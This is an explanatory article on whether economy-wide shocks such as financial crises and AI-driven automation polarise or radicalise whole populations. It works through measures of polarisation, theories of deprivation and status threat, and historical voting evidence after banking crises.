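# Automation, economic stress and polarisation: whether shared pressure radicalises a population, and how to measure it

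## What does it mean to say that economic pressure polarises a whole population?

Political polarisation is the movement of a population's opinions, or of its members' feelings about one another, towards opposing camps. People have long suspected that economic hardship encourages it, usually among those hit hardest, such as laid-off workers, people in debt and residents of towns that lost a factory. A broader claim is that when nearly everyone in a country comes under economic strain, whether from a financial crisis or from machines and software that take over paid work, the population as a whole becomes more polarised and more open to radical politics.

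The idea that economic pressure polarises a whole population draws on three bodies of research, mostly on narrower questions, and no founding paper states it in full. Economists and political scientists have counted votes for radical parties after banking crises. Others have compared voting in places with many industrial robots and places with few. Scholars of terrorism have studied how resentment among the wider public relates to violence by a few people.

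The question became pressing in 2026 because AI looked capable of displacing office workers as robots had displaced factory workers in some towns, but nearly everywhere at once. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs in fields such as law and finance within one to five years. Two apparent attacks in April 2026, on the homes of an AI executive and of a city councillor who had backed a data centre, then raised the question of whether such acts reflected a general mood.

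### Three claims in one

Economic pressure could make the average person angrier, or it could push people's attitudes further apart. It could also leave most people about where they were and enlarge the tail, which is the small share of a population at the extreme end of a distribution of attitudes. Any one can happen without the other two, as an example with four invented people can show.

Suppose four people all start at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means full contentment with the way the country works and 10 means a wish to tear the system down. If hard times move all four to 7, the average rises by two points and the mood is worse, but they still agree with each other. If instead two drop to 3, perhaps because they rally to the government, and the other two rise to 7, the group has split into two camps. The average is still 5, so a pollster who published only the average would report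 no change.

Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. At 7, 7, 7, 7, every distance is zero, so the variance is zero. At 3, 3, 7, 7, each person is 2 points from the mean of 5, so each squared distance is 4 and the variance is 4.

Anyone at 8 or above counts here as being in the extreme tail. Neither of the earlier moves put anyone there. Suppose the divided group now shifts from 3,3,7,7 to 4,4,4,8. The average stays at 5, but the squared distances from it are now 1, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance falls from 4 to 3. The group is less polarised as measured by variance, even though it now has its first extreme member.

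| Four invented people | Average | Variance | Number at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 7, 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Variance measures distance from the average, even when the average moves. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (Ginzburg, 2025) instead has the researcher fix a central position, and polarisation rises as people move away from it. The index is the average distance from that centre, with each distance taken as a fraction of the furthest anyone could go on that side. If the centre is 5, the furthest possible distance is 5 points. Everyone is 2 points away at both 7,7,7,7 and 3,3,7,7, so both groups score 2/5, or 0.4. With this centre, the index doesn't distinguish a population that has all moved the same way from one that has split. A stricter test in the same paper counts polarisation as higher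 only if every interval around the centre has lost people. It ranks both groups above 5,5,5,5 but doesn't rank them against each other. If the centre is moved to 7, the unanimous group scores 0 and the divided one about 0.29. A careful user can usually manage this sensitivity to the centre, but it matters a great deal for claims about pressure on everybody, because such pressure might move everybody in the same direction.

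The flexibility is useful because it can show changes that overall measures miss. Ginzburg found that between 2008 and 2012, polarisation in Americans' self-placement on a left-right scale fell around every position left of centre and rose around every position right of it. Over the same period, the variance of their self-placement fell by 0.52%, and the share placing themselves from 4 to 6 rose from 48.4% to 50.4%. Taken alone, these two changes look like a slight fall in polarisation.

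A wide spread also does not imply two camps. Four people at 2, 4, 6 and 8 form no camps, yet their variance is 5, higher than the 4 of the group at 3, 3, 7 and 7. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson separated dispersion from bimodality (two humps in the distribution) in 1996, and the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) still treats the distinction as basic. Bimodality has been hard to measure. According to *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024), the 1996 study used kurtosis, a statistic that other researchers later showed does not measure bimodality. Using a coefficient designed to measure bimodality, Lelkes found no evidence of growing polarisation in American survey answers from 1972 to 2012. Ginzburg's variance figures start to rise only after 2012, so both findings can be true.

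### Disagreement, dislike and violence

All of this concerns ideological polarisation, in which people's political positions move further apart. Affective polarisation, by contrast, is a growing dislike of the other political side compared with one's own. It is normally measured with the "feeling thermometer", a survey question that asks people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The measure is the rating people give their own party minus the rating they give the opposing party.

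Because the measure subtracts one rating from the other, an equal fall in both leaves it unchanged. Imagine a voter who rates her own party 70 and the other party 40, a gap of 30. If a recession sours her on politics and she lowers the ratings to 60 and 30, the gap is still 30. According to *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), most scholars use the gap, but some look only at dislike of the other side. By the second measure she has moved ten degrees, so the choice of measure can determine whether a general souring on politics counts as polarisation.

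*The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the gap between how warmly Americans rate their own party and the other party grew from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because people came to like the other party less. Between 2012 and 2016, however, the gap shrank because people had cooled towards their own party, so the decline was not a sign of reconciliation.

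It remains unclear how closely dislike of the other side follows disagreement with it. In Ginzburg's formal model, each voter's animosity grows with their ideological distance from the average member of the other camp, so a wider ideological divide around the boundary between the camps increases hostility. Experiments that present a candidate as more liberal or more conservative shift people's feelings accordingly. But Iyengar and colleagues treat dislike and disagreement as distinct, and point to settings where dislike grew while differences on the issues narrowed. They also cite Mason's finding that people whose party and ideology line up became more hostile to the other party without necessarily changing their positions. An economic shock could therefore raise affective polarisation without changing opinions on tax or welfare.

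Radicalisation also takes two forms. Radicalisation of opinion is growing support for extreme aims or for violence, without taking part in it. Radicalisation of action is movement towards taking part in illegal or violent political acts. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) represents each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people indifferent to a cause, through sympathisers and people who justify violence for it, to a few who feel a personal duty to commit violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and can move up one pyramid without moving up the other. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Some people with few or no radical ideas join in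 violence out of love for a friend or a taste for risk.

Votes for radical parties do not fit neatly into either pyramid. Voting is legal, so a vote for the far right or far left is not radicalisation of action. The voter may have an extreme aim, but may equally want to punish whoever was in office when the banks failed.

Terrorism research supports the economic claim less than one might expect. McCauley and Moskalenko note that Crenshaw made clear in 1981 that poverty was a poor explanation of radicalisation, since many terrorists came from middle-class and professional families. They attribute radicalisation of action to what happens to individuals and small groups, and at the mass level they describe only changes in public opinion. *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) lists three things that raise mass support for political violence: perceived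 threats from outside, dehumanisation of the other group, and the making of martyrs. The list does not include hardship, so if economic pressure does radicalise public opinion, it presumably works through one of these three, for instance by convincing people that outsiders are taking their livelihoods.

### What a country can feel

Researchers call a whole population's feeling "aggregate sentiment", and they can describe it by its average, its spread or the share of people who hold a view. Ordinary talk of a "collective feeling" mixes at least three meanings.

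In one sense, a population's economic stress is an average of private feelings. A survey could ask a thousand people how worried they are about money and average their answers. The respondents may never have met, and they don't need to know each other's answers.

Another measure is the share of people who hold a particular view, but the same change in opinion can raise or lower that share depending on the cutoff. When the four invented people moved from 3, 3, 7, 7 to 4, 4, 4, 8, the share at 7 or above fell from two in four to one in four, while the share at 8 or above rose from zero to one in four.

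People can also know that they share an emotion. In their 2020 review *Collective Emotions*, Goldenberg and colleagues use the term only for large-scale processes that emerge when people experience emotions together and that are hard to capture by studying each person alone. These processes depend largely on people's awareness of one another. *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages*, which deals with public health emergencies, treats interaction as the precondition, with people perceiving and altering one another's emotional states.

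*Tracking collective emotions in 16 countries during COVID-19* (Chauhan, Belhekar and colleagues, 2024) has a good example, in which India wins the football World Cup. If every viewer had watched the final alone and spoken to nobody, the national reaction would be an average of private feelings. In reality, a cricket fan who cares nothing for football would be unmoved by the match itself, but would step outside, find everyone else overjoyed, and end up proud too.

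People with money worries may or may not know that others share them. A million households might each receive a larger mortgage bill and worry in private, assuming that their neighbours are coping. Or they might learn from the news, from queues outside a bank or from talk at work that everyone is in the same trouble. The average level of worry could be the same in both cases, but in the second people know they have a common grievance, which is a condition for acting on it together.

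People can also be wrong about the national mood. Goldenberg, Saguy and Halperin, in *How group-based emotions are shaped by collective emotions*, observe that a person can feel something on behalf of a group that the rest of the group does not feel, so one person's anger on behalf of a country is weak evidence that the country is angry. Political scientists similarly distinguish perceived polarisation, which is how far apart the public thinks the parties are, from actual polarisation. Such beliefs may have effects of their own. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, call for more attention to perceived mass opinion, because the sense that others approve or disapprove can encourage or discourage political violence. To measure these beliefs, a survey would have to ask people what they think everyone else feels, not only what they feel themselves.

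### Shared and uneven shocks

Economic pressure can come from a shared shock, which is an economic change that reaches nearly everyone in a country at about the same time. It can also come from an uneven shock, which hurts some people or places and spares or benefits others.

Financial trouble and automation can each affect a whole population or only part of it. A banking collapse that freezes credit nationwide reaches almost every household, as does a burst of inflation. The failure of one regional lender does not, and a fall in house prices hurts recent buyers while it helps people who are still renting. A robot in a car plant displaces welders in one town and may make cars cheaper everywhere else. Software that can do part of nearly every office job might reach most of a workforce within a few years. Some shocks cause losses for a few people but fear among many. For example, when one bank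 lays off ten thousand people, clerks across the country worry that they will lose their jobs too.

Whether a shock is uneven or shared matters for the three versions of the claim. An uneven shock can polarise a group even if everyone it hits reacts the same way. If only two of the four invented people lose their jobs and move from 5 to 7, the group ends at 5, 5, 7, 7, with an average of 6 and a variance of 1, and the divide is between those who lost their jobs and those who didn't. If all four lose their jobs and react alike, they all end at 7, angrier but still in agreement. A shared shock can polarise people only if they respond to it differently.

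## Why would hardship shared by everyone push people apart?

*Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* (Stewart, McCarty and Bryson, 2020) presents a model in which a decline that lowers everyone's standard of living can split a population in two, and the split can outlast the decline. Shared hardship sometimes brings people together instead. The paper cites a review of twenty studies showing greater altruism among people who had lived through war, and early signs that COVID-19 lockdowns raised support for national leaders.

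Any explanation of why shared hardship would push people apart has to start from some difference between them. They might differ in what they expected from life, how much social standing they had to lose, whom they trust or whom they blame.

### Disappointed expectations

Relative deprivation is the feeling of having less than some standard, which is different from having little. Walker and Smith's *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research* traces the idea to a 1949 study by Stouffer and colleagues, who used it to explain why soldiers' satisfaction did not match their position in the army in the expected way.

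How much relative deprivation a shared shock causes depends largely on whom people compare themselves with. According to Walker and Smith, most working women compare themselves with other working women, not with their male colleagues. If people generally compare themselves with others in a similar position, a shared shock should cause little relative deprivation. For example, a clerk whose whole office takes the same pay cut doesn't fall behind her colleagues.

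Ted Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970), a classic study of political violence, uses another standard. His *Why Men Rebel Redux* (2011) restates the definition of deprivation as the gap people perceive between the goods and conditions of life they feel rightfully entitled to and those they think they can get and keep. Everyone in a country can experience that gap at once.

In an invented example, four people each earn 100. Two feel entitled to 100 and two, perhaps because they have just finished an expensive training course, feel entitled to 120. The gaps between what they feel entitled to and what they earn are 0, 0, 20 and 20, an average of 10. A recession then cuts every income to 80, and the gaps become 20, 20, 40 and 40. The average gap rises to 30, but the variance stays at 100 because every gap grew by the same amount. The tail of the distribution can still matter more than before. If a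 gap of 40 is enough to make someone want to tear the system down, the number of such people has gone from zero to two.

The spread grows only if expectations change too. Suppose the first two see that everyone is in the same trouble and decide that 80 is the most anyone can expect for now, while the other two still feel cheated. The gaps are now 0, 0, 40 and 40, so the average has fallen to 20 and the variance has quadrupled to 400. Relative deprivation therefore predicts a worse average and a larger tail after a shared shock, but a wider spread only if some people adjust their expectations and others don't.

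The J-curve theory, which the political scientist James Davies proposed in 1962, links these expectations to past growth. In this theory, revolution is most likely when a long period of rising expectations and living standards ends in a short, sharp reversal. Imagine a country where average income has climbed by 5 a year for ten years, from 100 to 150, so that people expect 155 next year. A crisis cuts it to 130, leaving a gap of 25 between expected and actual income. In a second country, income has been 150 for a decade and people expect it to stay there, so the same fall to 130 leaves a gap of 20. In a third country, income has stayed at 100 throughout, so people are the poorest of the three but have no gap.

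We can test the theory by comparing the first two countries, since both had the crisis but only one had the boom. *Income Growth and Revolutions* (Knutsen, 2014) used data on 150 countries from 1919 to 2003 to separate the effects of the boom and the crisis. Revolutions were more common after J-curves, but largely because of the economic crisis at the end rather than the growth before it. Low short-term growth raised the probability of both attempted and successful revolutions, while the effect of a country's income level was much less clear. This is decent evidence that downturns make revolution more likely, but weak evidence for the theory's claim about expectations.

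Even a wide gap may not lead to political action, because discontent is only one of three factors in Gurr's account. The others are people's beliefs about whether political action is justified and useful, and the balance between their capacity to organise and the government's capacity to repress or channel their anger. Charles Tilly, a leading critic, put organisation first, and Gurr later accepted that most research supports Tilly's view of it as the immediate source of political action. Walker and Smith worry that relative deprivation is a seductive explanation after the fact. A researcher who chooses the standard of comparison after a riot can nearly always find one that the rioters fell short of.

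### Lost standing

Status threat is the sense that one's standing in society is falling, whatever happens to one's income. Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, use it to connect the economic and cultural explanations of the populist right, which other scholars had treated as rivals. They measure subjective social status, the respect people believe society gives them, using a survey question that asks people to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder.

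In surveys from 15 countries in 2009, people who placed themselves lower on the social ladder were more likely to have voted for the populist right. The predicted probability rose from around 6 per cent at medium-high status to around 11 per cent at medium-low status, even after Gidron and Hall controlled for occupation, education, income and employment status. Because the difference remained among people with similar incomes, there is reason to doubt that a government could replace everything a job provides by replacing the wage.

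A job gives people a claim to respect as well as pay, and surveys have begun to cover what people get from work besides money. Gidron and Hall draw on the sociologist Michèle Lamont's interviews with working men who took pride in working hard and reliably finishing a job. They argue that respect has since shifted towards high levels of skill and entrepreneurialism. If so, a man could keep his job and his pay and still feel that he had lost status.

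Gidron and Hall expected the strongest reaction among people a few rungs up the social ladder, who have some status to defend and fear joining those below them. Their results only partly supported this. Support for the populist right did not rise in a straight line as status fell, but people a few rungs up stood out less than they had predicted. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) makes the claim more firmly, describing the far right's core supporters as people who feel they have something to lose, not necessarily those already at the bottom.

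People can feel that they have lost status in a shock that hits everyone, even though status is a ranking and an equal fall changes nobody's place. Gidron and Hall note that a country's average position on the ladder moves with, among other things, the performance of its economy, so people across a country can feel that they have lost standing together. People may also be comparing the present with the past. *Populism as a Problem of Social Integration* (Gidron and Hall, 2019) cites a poll in which 58 per cent of Britons who had voted to leave the European Union said life was worse than thirty years earlier, compared with 27 per cent of those who had voted to remain, although both groups had lived through the same period.

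A shared shock could therefore lower the average sense of standing, but under the status-threat explanation it would push people apart mainly where some groups feel they have fallen further than others. Gidron and Hall compared each group's sense of standing with the national average. Men without a college education lost ground relative to that average in ten of twelve developed democracies between about 1990 and 2014, while women with the same schooling narrowed the gap with them or overtook them. All of these findings are associations. Gidron and Hall had no surveys that followed the same people through the period, so they could not rule out that populist campaigns persuade supporters that they have lost respect.

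### Retreat to familiar partners

In the model by Stewart and colleagues, a population becomes divided merely because its people are cautious, without any envy or wounded pride. They belong to two groups of equal size, and each person repeatedly chooses whether to interact with a member of their own group or with an outsider. The model doesn't specify the kind of interaction, which could be a trade, a job or a shared project. Stewart and colleagues assume that people who are alike coordinate more easily, so interactions within a group are more likely to succeed. Success with an outsider is less likely but worth more, because outsiders bring different knowledge. These odds are the same for both groups.

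A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why someone would switch from one kind of partner to the other. A woman needs 1 unit to get by. A familiar partner always gives her 1 unit. An outsider gives her 3 units with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, an average of 1.8 units.

| Where she starts | After dealing with a familiar partner | After dealing with an outsider | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
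| 1 unit saved | 2 for certain | 4 (60%) or 1 (40%) | Outsider |
| No savings | 1 for certain | 3 (60%) or 0 (40%) | Familiar partner |
| 1 unit in debt | 0 for certain | 2 (60%) or −1 (40%) | Outsider |

With 1 unit saved, she can get by whatever happens, so she may as well choose the outsider for the higher average return. If she has no savings, the outsider leaves her short 40 per cent of the time, while the familiar partner never does. The outsider is as generous and reliable as before, but she can no longer absorb a failure. If she is in debt, the familiar partner can't get her up to 1, while the outsider gives her a 60 per cent chance. Stewart and colleagues call this "gambling for redemption". In their model, polarisation therefore rises when a good economy deteriorates but can fall in a desperate one.

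The paper itself uses a smooth curve in place of a fixed need of 1 unit. Each person makes five attempts. A familiar partner always pays 0.5, and an outsider pays 1 with probability 0.6. Let *x* be a person's average takings per attempt, plus a number for the state of the economy. With the paper's main settings, the person's utility, or success in life, is

e^(10*x*) / (1 + e^(10*x*)) × (1 + 0.1*x*).

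The first part is S-shaped. It is close to 1 when *x* is well above zero and close to 0 when *x* is well below, so zero works as a kind of poverty line. The second part adds a small reward for each further gain. When the economy is very good, with a value of 1, expected utility is about 1.16 for someone who deals only with outsiders and 1.15 for someone who deals only with familiar partners. At −0.2, dealing with familiar partners is slightly better, at 0.98 compared with 0.96 for outsiders. At −0.6, dealing with outsiders is much better again, at 0.51 compared with 0.27.

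The first two differences are tiny, but copying magnifies them. Occasionally one person observes another, and the better the other is doing, the more likely the observer is to adopt their habits. In simulations with 1,000 people, this copying was enough to switch most of the population from one habit to the other as the economy changed. Observers copy members of either group. Stewart and colleagues consider this a cautious assumption, because polarisation would be even harder to escape if people learned only from their own group.

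A recovery would undo the damage in the model as described so far, but not in the fuller version, where an approach to an outsider succeeds only if the outsider is also willing. The woman's 0.6 chance of success must therefore be multiplied by *s*, the share of outsiders who would agree. With 1 unit saved, she can expect 3 × 0.6 × *s*, or 1.8*s*, from approaching an outsider. This is more than the certain 1 she would get from a familiar partner only if *s* is above 1/1.8, or about 56 per cent.

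Suppose a recession has driven willingness down to 20 per cent. The economy recovers and she has her savings back, but approaching an outsider is now worth only 0.36 on average, so she sensibly stays with her own group. Everyone else makes the same calculation, so willingness never returns to 56 per cent. Nobody gains by switching first, even though they would each average 1.8 instead of 1 if they all switched together.

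Strain can push people apart even when it doesn't reach everyone. In another set of simulations, Stewart and colleagues made a tenth of the population richer and the rest poorer, while keeping average conditions the same. The poorer majority became cautious, and their caution spread to the rich. It persisted after inequality had fallen again.

The model of Stewart and colleagues predicts a change in polarisation, defined here as the average preference for dealing with one's own group. Polarisation is greatest when everybody has that preference, with no spread at all. People can therefore respond to a shared shock in the same way and still end up apart, because "stick to your own" sends the members of two groups in two directions. But nobody in the model has political opinions or dislikes anyone, so it takes a further assumption to conclude that withdrawal turns into hostility or produces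 a tail of extremists. Realistic conflict theory, an older account, includes hostility from the start. It supposes that hard times make groups compete for scarce resources, which turns outsiders into rivals, whereas the model treats them only as a risk that people can no longer take.

To test the idea, Stewart and colleagues looked at affective polarisation in the United States, partly because it affects how people behave. In one experiment they cite, partisans choosing between job candidates picked the one from their own party 80 per cent of the time, and often did so even when that candidate was less qualified. Across the presidential elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016, affective polarisation was higher in states with more unequal incomes. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but race and education had effects at least as strong. This evidence also concerns inequality, and the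 claims most relevant to a shared shock, that a general decline makes people retreat and that recovery doesn't bring them back, come only from the model.

### Who supplies the explanation

People in trouble look for someone to blame, and whom they choose depends partly on who is offering an explanation. Banking crises attract so much blame partly because a banker is an easier culprit than a machine. With automation, people can blame someone who had nothing to do with it. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) describes experiments in which people proposed laying off more immigrant workers when a company was cutting jobs to automate than when it was merely restructuring. It also cites evidence that people favour protection from foreign trade as a response to job losses even when technology or weak demand caused them. Such misdirected blame could turn a hardship into a perceived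 threat from outsiders, which Moskalenko and McCauley say is one of the things that raise mass support for violence.

Parties then compete to turn the distress into support for themselves. Anelli and colleagues found that automation brought the left no gains in Western Europe and, if anything, losses for the mainstream left, even though workers at higher risk of automation say in surveys that they want the government to do more to reduce inequality. They suggest this was because promises of compensation had become less credible as governments ran short of money, mainstream parties of left and right had grown alike on welfare policy, and the trade unions that once tied blue-collar workers to the left had weakened.

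Scholars disagree about how much the radical right offered these workers economically. Gidron and Hall wrote in 2017 that such parties had moved left on economics, which made them more plausible providers of jobs and protection. Anelli and colleagues think the parties' platforms are still not very redistributive, and that some workers turned to them anyway because economic distress had made those workers more hostile to immigrants.

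How people respond to hardship also depends on their starting position. According to Gidron and Hall, research suggests that people with the worst jobs or no job tend to prefer the radical left, presumably because it offers them benefits, while workers in somewhat better jobs lean to the radical right, especially if automation or outsourcing threatens their jobs.

If four people all start at 5 on a left–right scale and suffer the same loss, all four might move to 7 when only a radical-right party offers an explanation. If a radical-left party offers one too, they might split into 3, 3, 7 and 7, even though their distress is the same. Which parties offer an explanation therefore helps determine whether a shared shock moves the average or widens the spread. This can't be the only factor, because, as Gidron and Hall point out, Donald Trump won the American presidency in 2016 after decades in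 which the two main parties had been moving apart.

### When hardship unites people, or quietens them

Hardship could also produce solidarity, which would counteract all of these mechanisms. Stewart and colleagues suggest that polarised societies may need an outside event, such as a war, to re-establish a common national identity and get everyone to change their habits at the same time. They also cite research by Scheve and Stasavage which finds that progressive taxation came largely from ideas of fairness that took hold in wartime. War is a doubtful guide to recessions, though, because it usually comes with a foreign enemy and gives a government strong reasons to hold the country together. In a recession, people are left to look for someone to blame within their own country.

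Hardship might also lead most people to want more redistribution. In some well-known economic models, greater inequality strengthens the left because more voters stand to gain from taxing the rich. That would move average opinion to the left without necessarily widening the spread of opinion. Evidence on workers at risk of automation suggests that they do want more redistribution but do not reliably vote for left-wing parties.

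People may instead give up on politics. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and less confident in their ability to take part in politics or influence it. Such people may vote for a radical party, but they may just as easily not vote. If they don't vote, the average mood would be worse, but election results might not show it.

Which of these outcomes prevails probably depends a good deal on whether the burden is equal and people can see that it is. If people know that everyone has taken the same cut, comparisons with neighbours no longer hurt and some people will lower their expectations. The same average loss will leave many feeling cheated if a few are visibly doing well, or if people merely suspect it. It also matters whether the organisations people turn to, such as unions and parties, have members on both sides of existing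 divisions or only one.

Comparing countries with different safety nets would help to distinguish the mechanisms. In the model of Stewart and colleagues, people retreat because they are close to the line, so a government that keeps incomes well above it should prevent the split. The paper recommends this policy. If people split because they have lost standing, replacing their income would do much less, and countries that replaced most of the income lost in a downturn should polarise nearly as much as countries that replaced little.

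What happens when the economy recovers can also help tell these explanations apart. In a preprint of their paper, Stewart and colleagues suggest that a society may escape polarisation altogether if it recovers quickly enough from a disaster. After a slower recovery, anger caused by disappointed expectations should fade as incomes catch up with what people feel they are owed, whereas people who have stopped dealing with outsiders would go on avoiding them.

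## What happens to politics after financial crises?

In rich democracies, far-right parties have tended to gain votes after banking crises, while governing parties have lost support and protests have become more common. The broadest evidence comes from *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015), which matches the results of 827 general elections in 20 countries between 1870 and 2014 to 103 financial crises. Nationwide banking collapses are among the closest historical equivalents to a shared shock, so they help to test whether pressure on nearly everyone radicalises a population.

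Funke and colleagues count only banking crises, meaning bank runs or losses so heavy that banks fail, have to merge or need public rescue. A crash in share prices doesn't count on its own, so their results would apply to a slump caused by a fall in AI investment only if it also caused a banking crisis. Their election data go back to 1870, but the figures on far-right voting start in 1919 because there are too few sources to classify earlier parties.

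### Tracing votes year by year

To follow votes after a crisis, Funke and colleagues use local projections, a method that estimates the effect of a shock separately for each year after it. They start from the last year before the economy began to shrink, and work out how far the far-right vote had moved from that starting point one year later, two years later and so on up to five. For each interval they fit an equation of this form:

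change after *h* years = the country's usual change + *F* (if the recession came with a financial crisis) + *N* (if it did not) + adjustments for growth and inflation + error.

*F* is the extra change that typically follows a financial crisis, and *N* is the extra change that follows an ordinary recession. Plotting the five yearly values of *F* gives the path of the vote after a crisis.

In an invented example, three countries have banking crises. Their far-right votes have changed by 0, 1 and 2 percentage points after one year, and by 1, 2 and 6 after two. If the vote usually does not change and nothing else needs adjusting, *F* is 1 after one year and 3 after two. Three other countries have ordinary recessions, and their far-right votes change by −1, 0 and 1 over both intervals, so *N* is 0 each time. On average, the far right therefore gains 1 point more after a crisis than after an ordinary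 recession over one year, and 3 points more over two.

After financial crises, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30 per cent of its earlier level within five years, which would take a party from 6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. The underlying estimate is 32.8 log points, which is a rise of about 39 per cent and would take the party to 8.3 per cent. A simple comparison of the five years before a crisis with the five years after gives a bigger rise, from about 6 per cent of the vote to about 10, but it doesn't adjust for anything else that changed.

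Some parties gained far more than the average. Norway's Progress Party rose from 3.7 per cent of the vote in 1985 to 13 per cent in 1989, in the first election after the country's banking crisis. The overall result holds when Funke and colleagues leave out both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis, so it doesn't depend on the two most famous cases.

In data from 1919 to 2012, peaceful anti-government demonstrations nearly tripled after financial crises, violent riots doubled and general strikes rose by at least a third. Riots are the closest measure in these data of radicalisation of action, but their increase came from the interwar years. For the period after 1950, Funke and colleagues find almost no change in riots once they allow for long-term trends, while demonstrations still increased.

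Most of these effects fade within a decade. After the eighth year the far-right vote is no longer clearly above its starting level, although the best estimate for the tenth year is still as much as 20 per cent higher. This is some evidence against the idea that a crisis divides people permanently, as it can in the model of Stewart and colleagues. But that model is about whom people interact with, and someone who stops voting for a radical party can still avoid people on the other side.

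### Banking crises and other slumps

Financial crises usually bring recessions, so the far right might gain after them simply because people are poorer. To test this, Funke and colleagues compare financial crises with ordinary recessions and with severe slumps that involved no financial crisis. In each of these slumps, output per person fell faster than in the average financial-crisis recession. If hardship alone radicalised voters, the slumps should have helped the far right at least as much as financial crises did.

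Funke and colleagues conclude that neither ordinary recessions nor severe slumps had political effects similar to those of financial crises. Their estimates support this much better for the years after 1950 than for those between the wars.

| Change in far-right vote after five years (log scale, roughly per cent) | Financial crisis | Ordinary recession | Severe slump without a financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
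| 1919–1938 | 38.1 | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| 1950–2014 | 35.6 | 8.6 | 28.9 |
| Both periods | 32.8 | 7.5 | 11.6 |

Between the wars, the far right gained after every kind of downturn. It gained most after financial crises, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. After 1950, the far right gained little after ordinary recessions. It gained more after financial crises, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

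The post-war estimate for severe slumps, 28.9, is close to the one for financial crises, but so imprecise that the true effect could be below zero or more than twice as large. Estimates for earlier in the downturn are more informative. Two years into a severe slump, the far-right vote had barely changed (−1.5), while two years into a financial crisis it was up by 23.3.

Support for the government differs more clearly between financial crises and other severe slumps. After 1950, governing parties' share of the vote was about 9 per cent lower two years into a financial crisis, and about 9 per cent higher three years into a severe slump of another kind. Five years after a financial crisis, street protests had risen by about 30 per cent relative to their trend, compared with about 4 per cent after other severe slumps. A sharp fall in national income can evidently increase support for the government,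 at least for a while.

This is good evidence that a loss of output is not enough to radicalise a modern democracy. It is weaker evidence about hardship, because two countries can lose the same output while their households suffer differently. Economies also tend to recover slowly from financial crises, but Funke and colleagues adjust for growth only around the start of each recession, not during the years of stagnation that may follow. Some of the apparent effect of a banking crisis could therefore be the effect of a long slump.

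### A split or a turn to the right

Far-left parties did not make comparable gains. Their vote share shows no clear change after financial crises in any period, even though Funke and colleagues count some hard-to-place parties, such as Italy's Five Star Movement, as far left. Financial crises may therefore move some voters to the right rather than polarise the electorate.

Gains for the far right alone can both shift average opinion to the right and polarise it. Imagine 100 voters on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), with 5 of them at 0, 89 at 5 and 6 at 10. After a crisis, 4 of the voters in the middle move to 10. The average rises only slightly, from 5.05 to 5.25, but the variance rises from 2.75 to 3.69. Such gains don't increase ideological polarisation, however, if the new far-right voters already held far-right views and have only now found a party to vote for.

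The parties that gained after 1950 were also mostly right-wing populist, such as the UK Independence Party, and only to a lesser extent fascist or neo-Nazi. Many people who voted for these parties may not have wanted to overthrow anything.

Part of what Funke and colleagues call polarisation is fragmentation, which they measure as the chance that two randomly chosen members of parliament belong to different parties. If two parties split 100 seats equally, the chance is about 51 per cent. If a third party then takes 10 seats from each, it rises to about 65 per cent, whether the newcomers are extremists or moderates. Since 1950, parliaments have gained about one extra party in the years after a financial crisis, and governing parties have lost about 4.4 percentage points of the vote. Both changes make governing harder, but they can happen without voters' views moving further apart.

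Surveys measure opinion more directly. In *Resolving Debt Overhang*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013) used about 250,000 interviews from 60 countries in which people placed themselves on a ten-point political scale. They studied banking, currency, inflation and government debt crises. The share of people in the centre was smaller after three of these four types of crisis. Counting the two extremes separately for each type gives eight comparisons, and the share of people at the extreme grew in seven of them.

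The left does better in these surveys than in the election results. Both extremes grew after banking and currency crises, the far right grew after inflation crises, and the far left grew a lot after debt crises. One reason for the difference may be that Mian and colleagues cover poorer countries and more types of crisis. Another may be that people can move to the left without finding a far-left party they want to vote for.

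There are reasons to be cautious about the survey result. The surveys did not follow the same people, or even a fixed set of countries, through each crisis, so part of the change may be a composition effect, meaning that the average moved because different people were surveyed. Mian and colleagues also found a weaker effect on the ideological distance between parties in government and opposition, especially after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. In the United States, the typical crisis before 2008 had a negligible effect on how people placed themselves politically.

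### Blame, debt and bailouts

Funke and colleagues offer several reasons why financial crises might do more political damage than other slumps. Voters may excuse a recession caused by an oil shock or a war, but blame politicians and bankers for a crash that looks avoidable. Financial crises may also set debtors against creditors or widen inequality, and they usually end in bank bailouts, which are very unpopular. Funke and colleagues tested none of these explanations. Studies of Germany and Hungary have since provided evidence on blame and debt.

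The German evidence comes from the collapse of Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank, in July 1931. In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022) compared towns that depended on the bank with towns that didn't. They counted a town as exposed if it had a Danatbank branch or if the bank's corporate clients made up an unusually large part of its economy. Before the collapse, support for the Nazis had followed a similar path in both groups. Between the elections of September 1930 and July 1932, it grew by 2.9 percentage points more in the exposed towns.

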